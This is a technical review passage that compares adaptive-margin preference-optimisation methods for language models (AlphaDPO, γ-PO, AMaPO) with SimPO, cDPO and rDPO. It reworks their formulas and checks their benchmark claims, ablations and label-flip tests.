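The paper's abstract presents 58.7% and 35.7% as results across all three model families, but both come from Llama 3 with the new labels. Gemma 2 scored higher on both benchmarks. AlphaDPO beat SimPO in every row, by 1.0 to 3.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. Wu and colleagues put the average gain over the best baseline at 3 points, although the four differences average 2.25. On Arena-Hard with Mistral, AlphaDPO scored below CPO (23.8%), a method that also directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

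Some of AlphaDPO's gain over SimPO may come from the SimPO baseline. Meng and colleagues reported 32.1% for SimPO on Mistral Instruct, nearly the same as AlphaDPO's 32.3%, and 44.7% on Llama 3 Instruct. Wu and colleagues had to rerun SimPO because the models had changed since then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They list a SimPO search over β from 2 to 8 and γ up to 1.6, which excludes the β of 10 and γ of 3 that Meng and colleagues chose for Llama 3 with the new labels. Their SimPO run still scored above the original 53.7% in that setting, so the narrower search doesn't seem to have hurt it much.

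### Which parts of the method matter

Wu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of AlphaDPO in two settings. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| What sets the adaptive part of the margin | Llama 3, new labels | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SimPO) | 55.6 | 30.2 |
| Policy relative to reference (AlphaDPO) | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| Policy alone | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| Reference alone, in DPO's direction | 56.3 | 28.6 |
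| Reference alone, reversed | 56.3 | 32.2 |
| AlphaDPO without standardising M | 56.5 | 32.1 |

On Mistral, reversing the reference term alone gives almost the whole gain. That margin doesn't depend on how the policy changes, so a developer could calculate its raw value for every pair before training starts. On Llama 3, the reference term gives the same score in both directions, so the 0.7-point improvement over SimPO is little evidence about which pairs should get the larger margin. The full method does best in both settings, but the evidence that it works by tracking the policy's movement comes mainly from Llama 3.

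Standardising looks more important on Arena-Hard. Without it, the Llama 3 model's win rate there fell from 35.7% to 27.7%, well below SimPO's 33.6%.

When neither method averaged log-probabilities over tokens, AlphaDPO still beat SimPO by 1.5 to 2.0 points on all four starting models, but it only tied with DPO on Llama 3 with the new labels, at 51.1%. In the same comparison, SimPO reached 30.5% on Mistral without averaging, slightly more than with it, whereas Meng and colleagues had found that removing averaging lowered the result from 32.1% to 19.1%. Differences in tuning may explain this discrepancy. If so, tuning can affect results several times more than an adaptive margin does.

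### Tuning α and γ

These are the values that Wu and colleagues report for their main results:

| Starting model | β | γ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, new labels | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 Instruct | 10 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Performance improved on all four models as α rose from zero. Wu and colleagues recommend 0.05 as a default and describe the best values as close to 0.1 or 0.05, although they used 0.2 for both Llama 3 runs. The best value also depends on the benchmark. As α increased, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, while the Arena-Hard win rate corrected for style rose and then fell. Wu and colleagues list the need to tune α by hand as a limitation, and say that γ usually needs more careful tuning than α. AlphaDPO therefore adds α to SimPO's settings but keeps γ, the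 setting SimPO's developers most wanted to automate.

It is unclear from these numbers how much the margins vary between pairs. A copy of the README for the updated AlphaDPO code lists the same values of γ under the heading γ/β. If the listed values are γ/β, then γ is 1.5 for Llama 3 Instruct and 4 with the new labels, close to the 1.4 and 3 that Meng and colleagues used for SimPO. With the new labels, a pair two standard deviations above the mean would then have a margin of 4.4, only 10% above γ. If γ is instead 0.4, the same pair's margin is 0.8, twice γ. If the code multiplies both the listed value and the adaptive term by β, the margin is 8.

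Raising α didn't have the same side effects as raising γ in SimPO. The log-probabilities of preferred responses stayed roughly the same, and the implicit gaps spread out more as α decreased. This is surprising, because a rule that gives larger margins to the pairs furthest ahead should spread the gaps out as α increases.

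## Larger margins for pairs the model already separates: γ-PO

γ-PO is the method that Sun and colleagues propose in the paper with the work-stress example. It needs no grades, and its main version builds on SimPO, so it needs no reference model either. It sets each pair's margin from the implicit gap that the policy has at that moment, with larger margins for wider gaps.

Sun and colleagues start from the observation that most gaps are small. For a Mistral model under SimPO's loss, they measured an average gap of 0.18, with 80% of pairs between −0.37 and 0.84. They treat a gap near zero as a sign that a pair is ambiguous and its label unreliable, so they want such pairs to influence the policy less.

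But a narrow implicit gap can also mean that the policy hasn't learned the pair yet. The rewards in the work-stress example look like an outside judge's scores, which γ-PO never uses. For their main experiments, Sun and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. That procedure tends to produce large score gaps, so many narrow implicit gaps probably belong to clear pairs that the policy hasn't learned yet. *AMaPO* and *Margin Adaptive DPO* instead give larger margins to harder pairs.

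### Sharing out a fixed total

Before each update, γ-PO solves a small optimisation problem to choose the margins. It starts from the loss −log σ(Δ − γ), which rises as the margin climbs above the gap. Minimising this over γ alone would send every margin to minus infinity. Sun and colleagues therefore fix the average margin at a baseline γ₀ and let the pairs compete for shares of the total. With n pairs and a share p_i for pair i,

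γ_i = n · p_i · γ₀,

and the shares minimise

(average of −log σ(Δ_i − γ_i)) + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform).

Extra margin raises the loss least on pairs with wide gaps, so minimising the first term shifts margin towards them. The KL term penalises unequal shares, with strength τ. When τ is very large, every pair gets γ₀ and the method becomes SimPO. At τ = 0, the optimum makes γ_i − Δ_i the same for every pair that has any margin, so those pairs all have equal weight in the gradient. γ-PO's weighting therefore falls between SimPO's and a nearly equal one.

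The paper prints the KL term in this objective with the wrong sign. In both the main text and the appendix, the minus sign meant for the log-likelihood also applies to the KL term, which would reward unequal shares. With the Llama 3 settings, the minimum would give the whole total to a single pair. The gradient in Sun and colleagues' appendix adds the KL term as a penalty, and their convexity proof also requires this, so the mistake seems to be in the printed objective and not in the method.

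The solver works on 256 gaps, taken from the current batch and a queue of recent ones, because a small batch represents the overall distribution poorly. It runs 20 rounds of multiplicative updates, and the resulting margins are used in the ordinary loss.

### How far the margins differ

Setting the slope of the inner problem to zero gives

γ_i = C · γ₀ · e^(−(γ₀/τ) · σ(γ_i − Δ_i)),

where C is whatever constant makes the margins average γ₀. The factor σ(γ_i − Δ_i) is the pair's own gradient weight, so the harder a pair pulls, the smaller its margin. Since that weight lies between 0 and 1, the largest margin in a batch can be at most e^(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. As the gap widens, the margin rises from a lower plateau to an upper one, with the steepest part where gap and margin are similar. Sun and colleagues plot this sigmoid shape for all four of their models.

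| Starting model | β | Listed γ | β × listed γ | τ | Largest possible ratio of margins | Approximate range of plotted margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 1.49 | 2.75 to 4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 10 | 1.04 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 1.28 | 4.4 to 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 2.72 | 1.5 to 5.0 |

For three of the models, the plotted margins match the listed γ values only when those values are multiplied by β, so the list probably gives γ/β. (AlphaDPO's settings have the same ambiguity.) Mistral's plotted margins fit neither reading and may come from a run with different settings.

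We can illustrate the effect on training using Llama 3, with γ₀ = 4 and τ = 10, if we assume that a pair with a gap of 4 gets a margin of 4.

| Implicit gap Δ | Weight with a fixed margin of 4 | γ-PO margin | γ-PO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.9997 | 3.28 | 0.9993 |
| 0 | 0.982 | 3.32 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 3.52 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 4.00 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 4.81 | 0.040 |

γ-PO lowers the weight of a pair with no gap by less than 2%. Its main effect is at the other end, where it more than doubles the weight of a pair with a gap of 8. Relative weights matter more than absolute ones, though, and they do change a lot. The pair with no gap pulls 55 times as hard as the wide one under the fixed margin and 24 times as hard under γ-PO.

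γ-PO gives the smallest margins to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order, not to pairs with a gap near zero. As in AlphaDPO, this gives almost no protection against a wrong label, because the weight at Δ = −4 stays above 0.999.

On Mistral, γ-PO barely changes the margin from pair to pair. The plotted margins stay within about 0.03 of 0.25, and the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so every pair's weight is within 0.01 of its weight under a fixed margin of 0.25.

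Sun and colleagues tested τ on Gemma at 1, 3, 10, 20 and 30. All three win rates rose up to 20 and fell at 30. With γ₀ = 5, the margins in a batch can differ 148-fold at τ = 1 but by no more than 28% at τ = 20, so the best setting on Gemma adapted the margins fairly mildly. The tuned values of τ for the four models range from 3 to 20. Sun and colleagues list the need to tune τ as a limitation, and γ₀ still needs tuning too.

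### Label smoothing and rDPO

The theoretical argument for γ-PO compares it with label smoothing, an older way of coping with wrong labels. Suppose that each label has a probability ε of being the wrong way round. Label smoothing trains on a mixture of both directions,

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ),

which is MMPO's loss with the same soft target, 1 − ε, for every pair. Applied to DPO, it goes by the name of conservative DPO, or cDPO.

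Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that this loss is biased, because its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. Their alternative, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the reversed term and rescales:

[ −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ) ] / (1 − 2ε).

The average of this loss over random flips equals the clean DPO loss exactly. The two corrections move the gradient weight in opposite directions. cDPO subtracts ε from DPO's weight, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1:

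| Implicit gap Δ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 |

cDPO stops widening a gap at about 2.2 and narrows it beyond that. rDPO pulls harder than DPO on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. It relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, so that the extra pulls in the wrong direction cancel out on average. This costs data. In their theory, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips and 25 times at 40%. When each pair has only one label, rDPO's weight also never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so training keeps widening even very large gaps at a steady rate.

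Chowdhury and colleagues tested both losses on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. On Anthropic's HH data, with ε set to 0.1, rDPO again came first and cDPO last for both GPT2-Large and Llama 2 7B. Smoothing therefore did worse than plain DPO in these tests. However, *CompassDPO* (2026) later flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that both cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in results, although results still dropped noticeably at higher flip rates.

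The formula Sun and colleagues print for rDPO is the formula for cDPO. If their code follows it, their baseline is the loss that performed worse of the two in Chowdhury and colleagues' own tests.

### Whether γ-PO smooths labels

Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair, larger for ambiguous pairs and smaller for clear ones. Their Theorem 3.1 sets the γ-PO loss equal to the smoothed loss and solves for ε. Write δ = γ_i − γ₀ for the change in the pair's margin. If δ is small beside the gap, then

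ε ≈ δ · σ(γ₀ − Δ) / [ log(1 + e^(Δ+γ₀)) − log(1 + e^(γ₀−Δ)) ].

The condition fails where the method most depends on it, because the denominator approaches zero as the gap does, while δ does not. In the Llama 3 example, a pair with a gap of 0.1 gets a margin of about 3.33, so δ is −0.68, nearly seven times the gap in magnitude. The formula then gives ε = −3.4, which can't be a probability. Sun and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that most margins end up near γ₀ as training converges. That keeps δ small, but the gap in a near tie is close to zero, and δ would have to be even smaller.

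The sign of ε is also a problem, even where the condition roughly holds. For a correctly ranked pair, smoothing raises the loss and a smaller margin lowers it, so the two can match only if ε is negative. The formula gives ε = −0.11 for a gap of 2. Sun and colleagues' claim that ε falls as the gap widens holds if δ is fixed and positive, but in γ-PO δ changes with the gap and is negative for narrow gaps.

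Matching gradient weights is a fairer comparison, because training depends on gradients and not on the loss value. Reducing the margin and smoothing the label both lower the weight, so the signs now agree and the intuition is right about the direction. But the smoothing is slight, with an equivalent ε of about 0.9% at a gap of 0 and 3% at a gap of 2 for the Llama 3 settings. Unlike cDPO, reducing the margin never reverses the gradient on a pair.

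### Benchmark results

Sun and colleagues trained four chat models. In the table, "smoothed" means SimPO with the loss they call rDPO, and all figures are percentage win rates.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: SimPO | Smoothed | γ-SimPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | Smoothed | γ-SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 31.5 | 36.5 | 37.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3 | 28.9 | 31.2 | 20.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
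| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 64.8 |

γ-SimPO beats SimPO in every row, but several of the gains are small beside the error. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard error for γ-SimPO is 1.48 points on Llama 3 and 1.39 on Mistral, with similar errors for SimPO. The gains there are 1.1 and 1.9 points. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 2 points, though it is probably lower in practice because both models answer the same questions. Only Qwen's gain of 5.7 points is clearly larger than that. The Arena-Hard gains are firmer, since the 95% confidence intervals for SimPO and γ-SimPO don't overlap on Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen.

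Some of those gains don't seem to depend on treating pairs differently. On Llama 3, uniform smoothing raised the Arena-Hard score by 5.0 points, compared with 5.8 for γ-SimPO. On Qwen, it came within 0.2 points of γ-SimPO's length-controlled win rate. The best evidence for γ-PO itself is Gemma's Arena-Hard score, which was 3.4 points higher than with smoothing.

On Mistral, γ-SimPO gained about 2 points on both benchmarks even though its margins hardly varied, so tuning or chance could account for the gain. The two methods may have used different baseline margins, since the listed search for SimPO's γ starts at 0.3 but the value listed for γ-SimPO on Mistral is 0.15. The strength of the baseline also matters on Llama 3. In a similar setting, Wu and colleagues' run of plain SimPO scored 55.6%, slightly above γ-SimPO's 55.4%.

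The paper's headline improvement of 4.4% is relative. It matches γ-SimPO's average relative lead over the best competing method on each measure, across four models and three win rates. That lead averages about 1.5 percentage points. The average gain over SimPO alone is 3.5 points.

Sun and colleagues also applied the method to DPO. DPO has no constant margin γ₀ to distribute across pairs, so γ-DPO adds one. Comparing γ-DPO with plain DPO therefore tests the added margin and its adaptation together. γ-DPO had the highest average of the DPO variants on Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. On Llama 3 it averaged 42.0, level with the smoothed loss and behind the 42.9 of β-DPO, which adapts β from batch to batch but does not change the margin.

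γ-PO barely increases training compute. Averaged over the four models, γ-SimPO used 17.25 GPU-hours and SimPO used 17.17, an increase of 0.5%. The increase for DPO was 0.7%.

### The label-flip test

If γ-PO protects against bad labels, its lead should grow as the labels get worse. Sun and colleagues retrained Mistral with 10% and then 20% of the labels flipped at random. The figures average the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard win rate.

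| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| SimPO, smoothed | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| SimPO with β-DPO's rule | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| γ-SimPO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |

γ-SimPO has the highest average at every level, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it handles flipped data better. But it also loses the most. Its lead over SimPO is 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 at 10% flips and 1.6 at 20%. It starts higher and declines slightly faster, which isn't what robustness to noise would look like. At 20% flips, SimPO with β-DPO's rule had the better score on both AlpacaEval 2 measures, and γ-SimPO owed its overall lead to Arena-Hard. With differences this small, the order of the methods could easily change in another run.

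Random flipping is also an awkward test of Sun and colleagues' premise that errors gather in near ties, because it reverses clear pairs just as often. If the policy learns the right answer from the rest of the data, a flipped clear pair tends to end up with a negative gap, where the smaller margin has the least effect.

### A test by another group

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, used γ-PO as a baseline for their method of correcting noisy labels. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Phi-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B on UltraFeedback and compared each trained model with one trained by plain DPO on seven sets of prompts. γ-PO's win rate against DPO averaged 50.7% over the 21 comparisons, ranging from 46% to 53%. cDPO averaged 46.1%, and ROPO, which combines a noise-aware loss with filtering of suspicious pairs, averaged 56.9%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 7B model's responses as a check, γ-PO won 51.25%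 of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 52.5% on another set of prompts.

These results suggest that γ-PO makes little difference to DPO on these models. However, Cho and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned γ-PO less carefully than its inventors did. Tuning matters for γ-PO because its best τ varied more than sixfold between models.

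## Larger margins for pairs the model gets wrong: AMaPO

AMaPO computes margins from the policy's own gaps, as γ-PO does, but gives the larger margins to pairs with narrow or negative gaps. Deng and colleagues argue that existing losses put too much gradient on pairs the policy already ranks correctly, which they call overfitting, and too little on pairs it ranks wrongly, which they call underfitting. Both terms describe how strongly a pair affects the update at one moment in training, whereas overfitting usually means doing better on training data than on new data.

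AMaPO builds on SimPO. Its reward is still the average log-probability per token, which requires no reference model, but it computes the margin from each batch instead of using a hand-tuned constant γ.

### The four cases

The diagnosis sorts pairs by whether the policy ranks them correctly and whether the gap Δ has reached the margin γ. For DPO, Δ here includes only the policy's log-probabilities, so the reference term is the margin γ.

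| Case | Policy's ranking | Gap and margin | Gradient weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Δ ≥ γ | 0.50 or less | Ideal |
| 2 | Correct | Δ < γ | Above 0.50 | Overfitting |
| 3 | Wrong | Δ ≥ γ | 0.50 or less | Underfitting |
| 4 | Wrong | Δ < γ | Above 0.50 | Ideal |

A clearly misranked pair has a negative gap, so it can only fall into case 3 if the margin is negative too. DPO's built-in margin is often negative. The earlier example, with a margin of −4 and a gap of −1, belongs to case 3, and its weight of 0.05 is the problem Deng and colleagues have in mind. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also objects that a policy that prefers the worse response can still reach a low loss when the margin is negative. Its own losses keep the margin at zero or above. SimPO's margin is always positive, so the complaint against SimPO is only about case 2.

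The claim that DPO overfits is less clear. Every pair starts with Δ = γ and a weight of 0.50, so a correctly ranked pair enters case 2 only if training narrows its gap. But if the reference model already separates a pair by 4, its weight without a margin would be 0.018, so DPO's margin greatly increases that pair's gradient, even though the table lists it as "ideal".

The classification of pairs also changes more abruptly than the loss does. Under SimPO with γ = 1, a pair with a gap of 0.9 has a weight of 0.52 and counts as overfitting, while a pair with a gap of 1.1 has a weight of 0.48 and counts as ideal. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse the margin's immediate effect on the gradient, not how the policy changes over training.

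### The ideal margin and its stand-in

The "oracle ranking margin" γ* is the difference between the two responses' true rewards. The ideal adaptive margin equals γ* while the pair's gap is below γ*, and zero once the gap has passed it. The ideal margin is therefore graded, much like ODPO's, with a cut-off. If the scores in the work-stress example were true rewards, γ* would be 0.1 for the near tie and 0.7 for the clear pair. The clear pair's weight would drop from 0.50 to 0.33 as its gap passed 0.7. Training would still widen the gap after that, because the gradient is nonzero even when the margin is zero.

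Even this ideal breaks the rules of the table. Suppose the clear pair has a gap of 0.3. The policy ranks it correctly, the margin is 0.7 and the weight is 0.60, which is case 2. Widening the gap further seems reasonable, since it is less than half of what it should be. The flaw is in the table, which treats a pair as learned as soon as the policy ranks it correctly.

Nobody knows γ*, so AMaPO uses μ, the average gap in the current batch. The paper supports this with a lemma from earlier work on DPO, which shows that for any reward function under Bradley-Terry, some policy encodes it as β log π(y). The lemma guarantees that a policy with the true rewards exists, but not that the policy in training is close to it, especially early in training. The average also gives every pair in the batch the same target, whether the pair is a near tie or a clear preference, while γ* differs from pair to pair.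 Deng and colleagues note that the quality of the starting model and noise in the data could affect how well the average works.

If AMaPO used μ as the margin for below-average pairs and zero for the rest, it would be the same as the ungraded rule for reward models in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*. AMaPO adds normalisation and an exponential.

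### The algorithm

For each batch, AMaPO goes through these steps:

1. Compute every pair's implicit gap Δ with SimPO's reward, leaving out the constant margin.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation s of the gaps.
3. Compute d = max( μ · (μ − Δ)/s, 0 ) for each pair.
4. Set the pair's margin to zero if d = 0, and to β · e^d if d is positive.
5. Update the policy on −log σ(Δ − margin), with a stop-gradient on the margin.

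The normalised difficulty (μ − Δ)/s is the number of standard deviations by which a pair falls below the average. If μ is positive, pairs above the average get d = 0 and no margin.

The exponential in step 4 is meant to speed up learning on hard pairs and to bring in perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average log-probability per token. Earlier work found that perplexity tracks text quality well. According to the paper's appendix, e^μ is the geometric mean, over the batch, of the rejected response's perplexity divided by the preferred one's. The derivation leaves out β. With β included, e^μ is that mean raised to the power β, so at β = 3 a ratio of 1.2 becomes 1.73. The appendix also multiplies log-probabilities by length, whereas computing perplexity requires dividing by it. These slips don't change the algorithm, but they make the link to perplexity less simple than the paper presents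 it.

The developer still has to choose β and the learning rate. The tuned β is 3 for both Llama 3 models and 2 for both Mistral models. In the paper's search on Llama 3 base, win rate and ranking accuracy both peak near β = 3.

### Testing the formula

The table compares AMaPO's weights with those under no margin and under a constant margin of 1, using β = 3 and a batch with μ = 0.5 and s = 1.

| Implicit gap Δ | d | AMaPO margin | Weight, no margin | Weight, constant margin of 1 | Weight, AMaPO |
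|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.00 | 8.15 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 4.95 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 3.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0.005 | 3.02 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The margin jumps from 0 to 3 as the gap drops below the average, because e^d is at least 1 however small d is. Pairs with gaps of 0.51 and 0.49 are nearly identical, and the policy ranks both correctly, but the first gets a weight of 0.38 and the second 0.93. AMaPO therefore overfits the second pair, in Deng and colleagues' sense, more than the constant margin does. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 19% of the pairs in this batch have gaps between zero and the average, so they get a margin despite being ranked correctly.

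Dividing the margin by β, as with SimPO, gives the separation per token. In AMaPO, this separation is at least 1 for every pair that has a margin, which corresponds to tokens in the preferred response being on average at least 2.7 times as probable as those in the rejected one. Meng and colleagues' tuned values for SimPO ranged from 0.12 to 0.80, so AMaPO sets a higher target for below-average pairs than any of those SimPO runs did, whatever the value of β.

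The exponential also does little for the hardest pairs. A weight can't exceed 1, and the weights of all the below-average pairs are already close to 1. The pair at −1.5 gets only 8% more weight than the one at 0.49. If d itself were the margin, it would get about 2.4 times as much. Most of the extra gradient from the exponential goes to pairs just below the average, where it is least needed.

Deng and colleagues recommend a slightly higher learning rate than SimPO's because they expect smaller gradients when only some pairs have a margin. The printed formula doesn't obviously make the gradients smaller. If we again assume normally distributed gaps, the average weight in this batch is about 0.60 for both AMaPO and a constant margin of 1.

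A negative batch average causes a worse problem. The final factor of μ in step 3 then reverses the sign, so above-average pairs get margins and below-average pairs get none, which is the opposite of what the method is for. With μ = −0.5, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 1.5 gets a margin of 8.15, which raises its weight from 0.18 to almost 1. A badly misranked pair with a gap of −2.5 gets no margin and has a weight of 0.92. The conference version and the longer version of the paper print the same formula, and the appendix doesn't discuss the sign of μ.

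Negative averages are probably not rare early in training. Chen and colleagues found that, with length correction, chat models ranked barely more than half of validation pairs correctly, which suggests an average gap near zero before preference training. When the average is near zero, a small difference between batches decides which half of the pairs gets a margin of 3 or more. The problem should fade as training widens the gaps. A programmer could also easily avoid it, for instance by giving no margins in any batch whose average is negative. If the released code does something similar, only the printed formula is wrong.

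### AMaPO against SimPO on AlpacaEval 2

The experiments follow the SimPO setup, in which only the Instruct models train on their own responses. Win rates are percentages.

| Starting model | Length-controlled: SimPO | AMaPO | Raw: SimPO | AMaPO | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 22.0 | 26.4 | 20.3 | 21.4 | −11% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 41.3 | −3% |
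| Mistral base | 21.5 | 24.3 | 20.8 | 20.6 | −9% |
| Mistral Instruct | 32.1 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 35.1 | −3% |

AMaPO has a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO on all four models, by 2.75 points on average. AlphaDPO does slightly better than AMaPO on Llama 3 Instruct, at 46.6%. AMaPO's raw win rate is only 0.5 points higher than SimPO's on average. Much of its advantage is therefore that it wins about as often as SimPO with shorter answers, which is useful but different from writing answers that the judge prefers outright.

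The standard error of each difference is around 2 points if the runs are independent. Only the 4.4-point gain on Llama 3 base is clearly larger than that. The paper reports tuning every competing method, but its scores for the SimPO baseline on Llama 3 Instruct and both Mistral models are identical to those Meng and colleagues published. If they were taken from the earlier paper, differences in software or model versions could account for part of a gain of this size.

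### RM-Bench and style

Because the diagnosis is about ranking, Deng and colleagues also tested the policies on *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of about 1,330 prompts that checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has three good and three bad responses, with one of each in a concise style, in detailed plain text, and in detailed text with markdown formatting. Each good response is compared with each bad one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is Easy if the good response has the more elaborate style, Normal if the styles match, and Hard if the bad response has the more elaborate style. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

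| Starting model | Easy: SimPO | AMaPO | Normal: SimPO | AMaPO | Hard: SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 87.5 | 87.8 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 23.3 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 86.1 | 85.7 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 22.4 | 24.0 |
| Mistral base | 86.3 | 86.4 | 58.7 | 62.5 | 23.5 | 25.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | 89.0 | 91.4 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 17.8 | 15.9 |

The Normal column is the fairest test because style doesn't indicate which response is correct, and AMaPO gains between 1.1 and 3.8 points there. On Hard comparisons it gains about 2 points on three models and loses about 2 on Mistral Instruct. Even the best policy in the table picks the wrong response in three out of four Hard comparisons, whereas random guessing would be wrong in half. *RM-Bench* found that leading reward models also have difficulty scoring above chance when style favours the wrong response.

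DPO shows the same pattern more strongly, scoring 90% to 92% on Easy comparisons and 13% to 19% on Hard ones. Deng and colleagues take this to confirm that DPO overfits to simple patterns and underfits misranked pairs. I don't think the benchmark can show that, since "Hard" refers to style, not to the pairs a policy misranked during training. A policy that learned to favour long, well-formatted answers would get the same scores, whatever margin it was trained with.

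The improvement over SimPO is also uneven across subjects. On average, AMaPO gains 3.3 points on safety prompts and about 1 point on chat prompts. In mathematics and code, both methods score 52% to 56% and are always within a point of each other, although the paper describes a significant improvement there.

### The ablation

The most direct test of the design removes one part at a time from AMaPO on the two Llama 3 models.

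| Version | Base: length-controlled | Raw | MT-Bench | Instruct: length-controlled | Raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMaPO | 26.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 | 46.1 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| No normalisation | 24.8 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 44.2 | 39.6 | 7.0 |
| No exponential | 24.0 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 47.1 | 42.9 | 7.0 |
| Neither ("w/o adaptive") | 20.7 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 47.2 | 42.5 | 7.0 |
| No zero-margin rule | 22.3 | 21.1 | 6.6 | 48.6 | 45.0 | 6.7 |
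| SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 6.6 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 7.0 |

On the base model, removing any component lowers both win rates. Removing the whole adaptive part, which the paper defines as the normalisation and the exponential together, causes a 5.6-point drop and leaves the policy below SimPO. On the Instruct model, the full method ranks fourth of the five versions. Removing the adaptive part raises the length-controlled win rate from 46.1% to 47.2%, and removing only the zero-margin rule raises it to 48.6%.

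Removing the adaptive part probably leaves the plain rule, which sets the margin to the batch average for below-average pairs and to zero for the rest. If so, this version is the closest to the ideal margin in the paper's theory. It beats SimPO on the Instruct model but does worse than SimPO on the base model.

Deng and colleagues conclude from the same table that all the parts are essential. For the Instruct model they rely on MT-Bench, where removing any component lowers the score from 7.2, usually to about 7.0. Drops that small are weak evidence, given how little MT-Bench separated methods in the SimPO comparison. Removing the zero-margin rule lowers the score further, to 6.7, and that drop may be real. But on the base model, the version without that rule has the highest MT-Bench score of the five, so MT-Bench doesn't consistently support the rule either.

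The zero-margin rule matters most for the diagnosis because it stops AMaPO from adding gradient to pairs the policy separates well. If that gradient were mostly waste, restoring it should hurt both models. It hurts the base model by 4.0 points but helps the Instruct model by 2.5. The standard error on each difference is roughly 2 points, so the Instruct result could be chance. Still, the diagnosis predicted a loss, and the raw win rate rose by 3.7 points.

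Length explains much of the drop on the base model. Without the zero-margin rule, its answers were 20% longer, and the raw win rate was almost the same as before (21.1% against 21.4%). On the Instruct model, answers were only 3% longer. Deng and colleagues suggest that a policy becomes biased towards longer responses when it keeps training on correctly ranked pairs, since preferred responses in existing datasets tend to be longer. That seems right to me for the base model, and it suggests that the zero-margin rule helps more by controlling length than by avoiding wasted gradient. The two models also trained on different data. Pairs sampled from the policy itself may still be useful for training after the policy ranks them correctly, but the ablation can't separate that from the other differences between the models.

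### When more attention to hard pairs hurts

The appendix varies the number of pairs used to estimate the average gap while keeping the number of updates fixed. A larger batch gives a more precise average, so results should improve if the average is a good stand-in for the ideal margin.

| Measure | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 (default) | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 27.9 | 26.4 | 22.1 |
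| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 23.5 | 21.4 | 20.8 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 24.5 | 25.4 | 25.8 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 88.2 | 87.8 | 87.5 |

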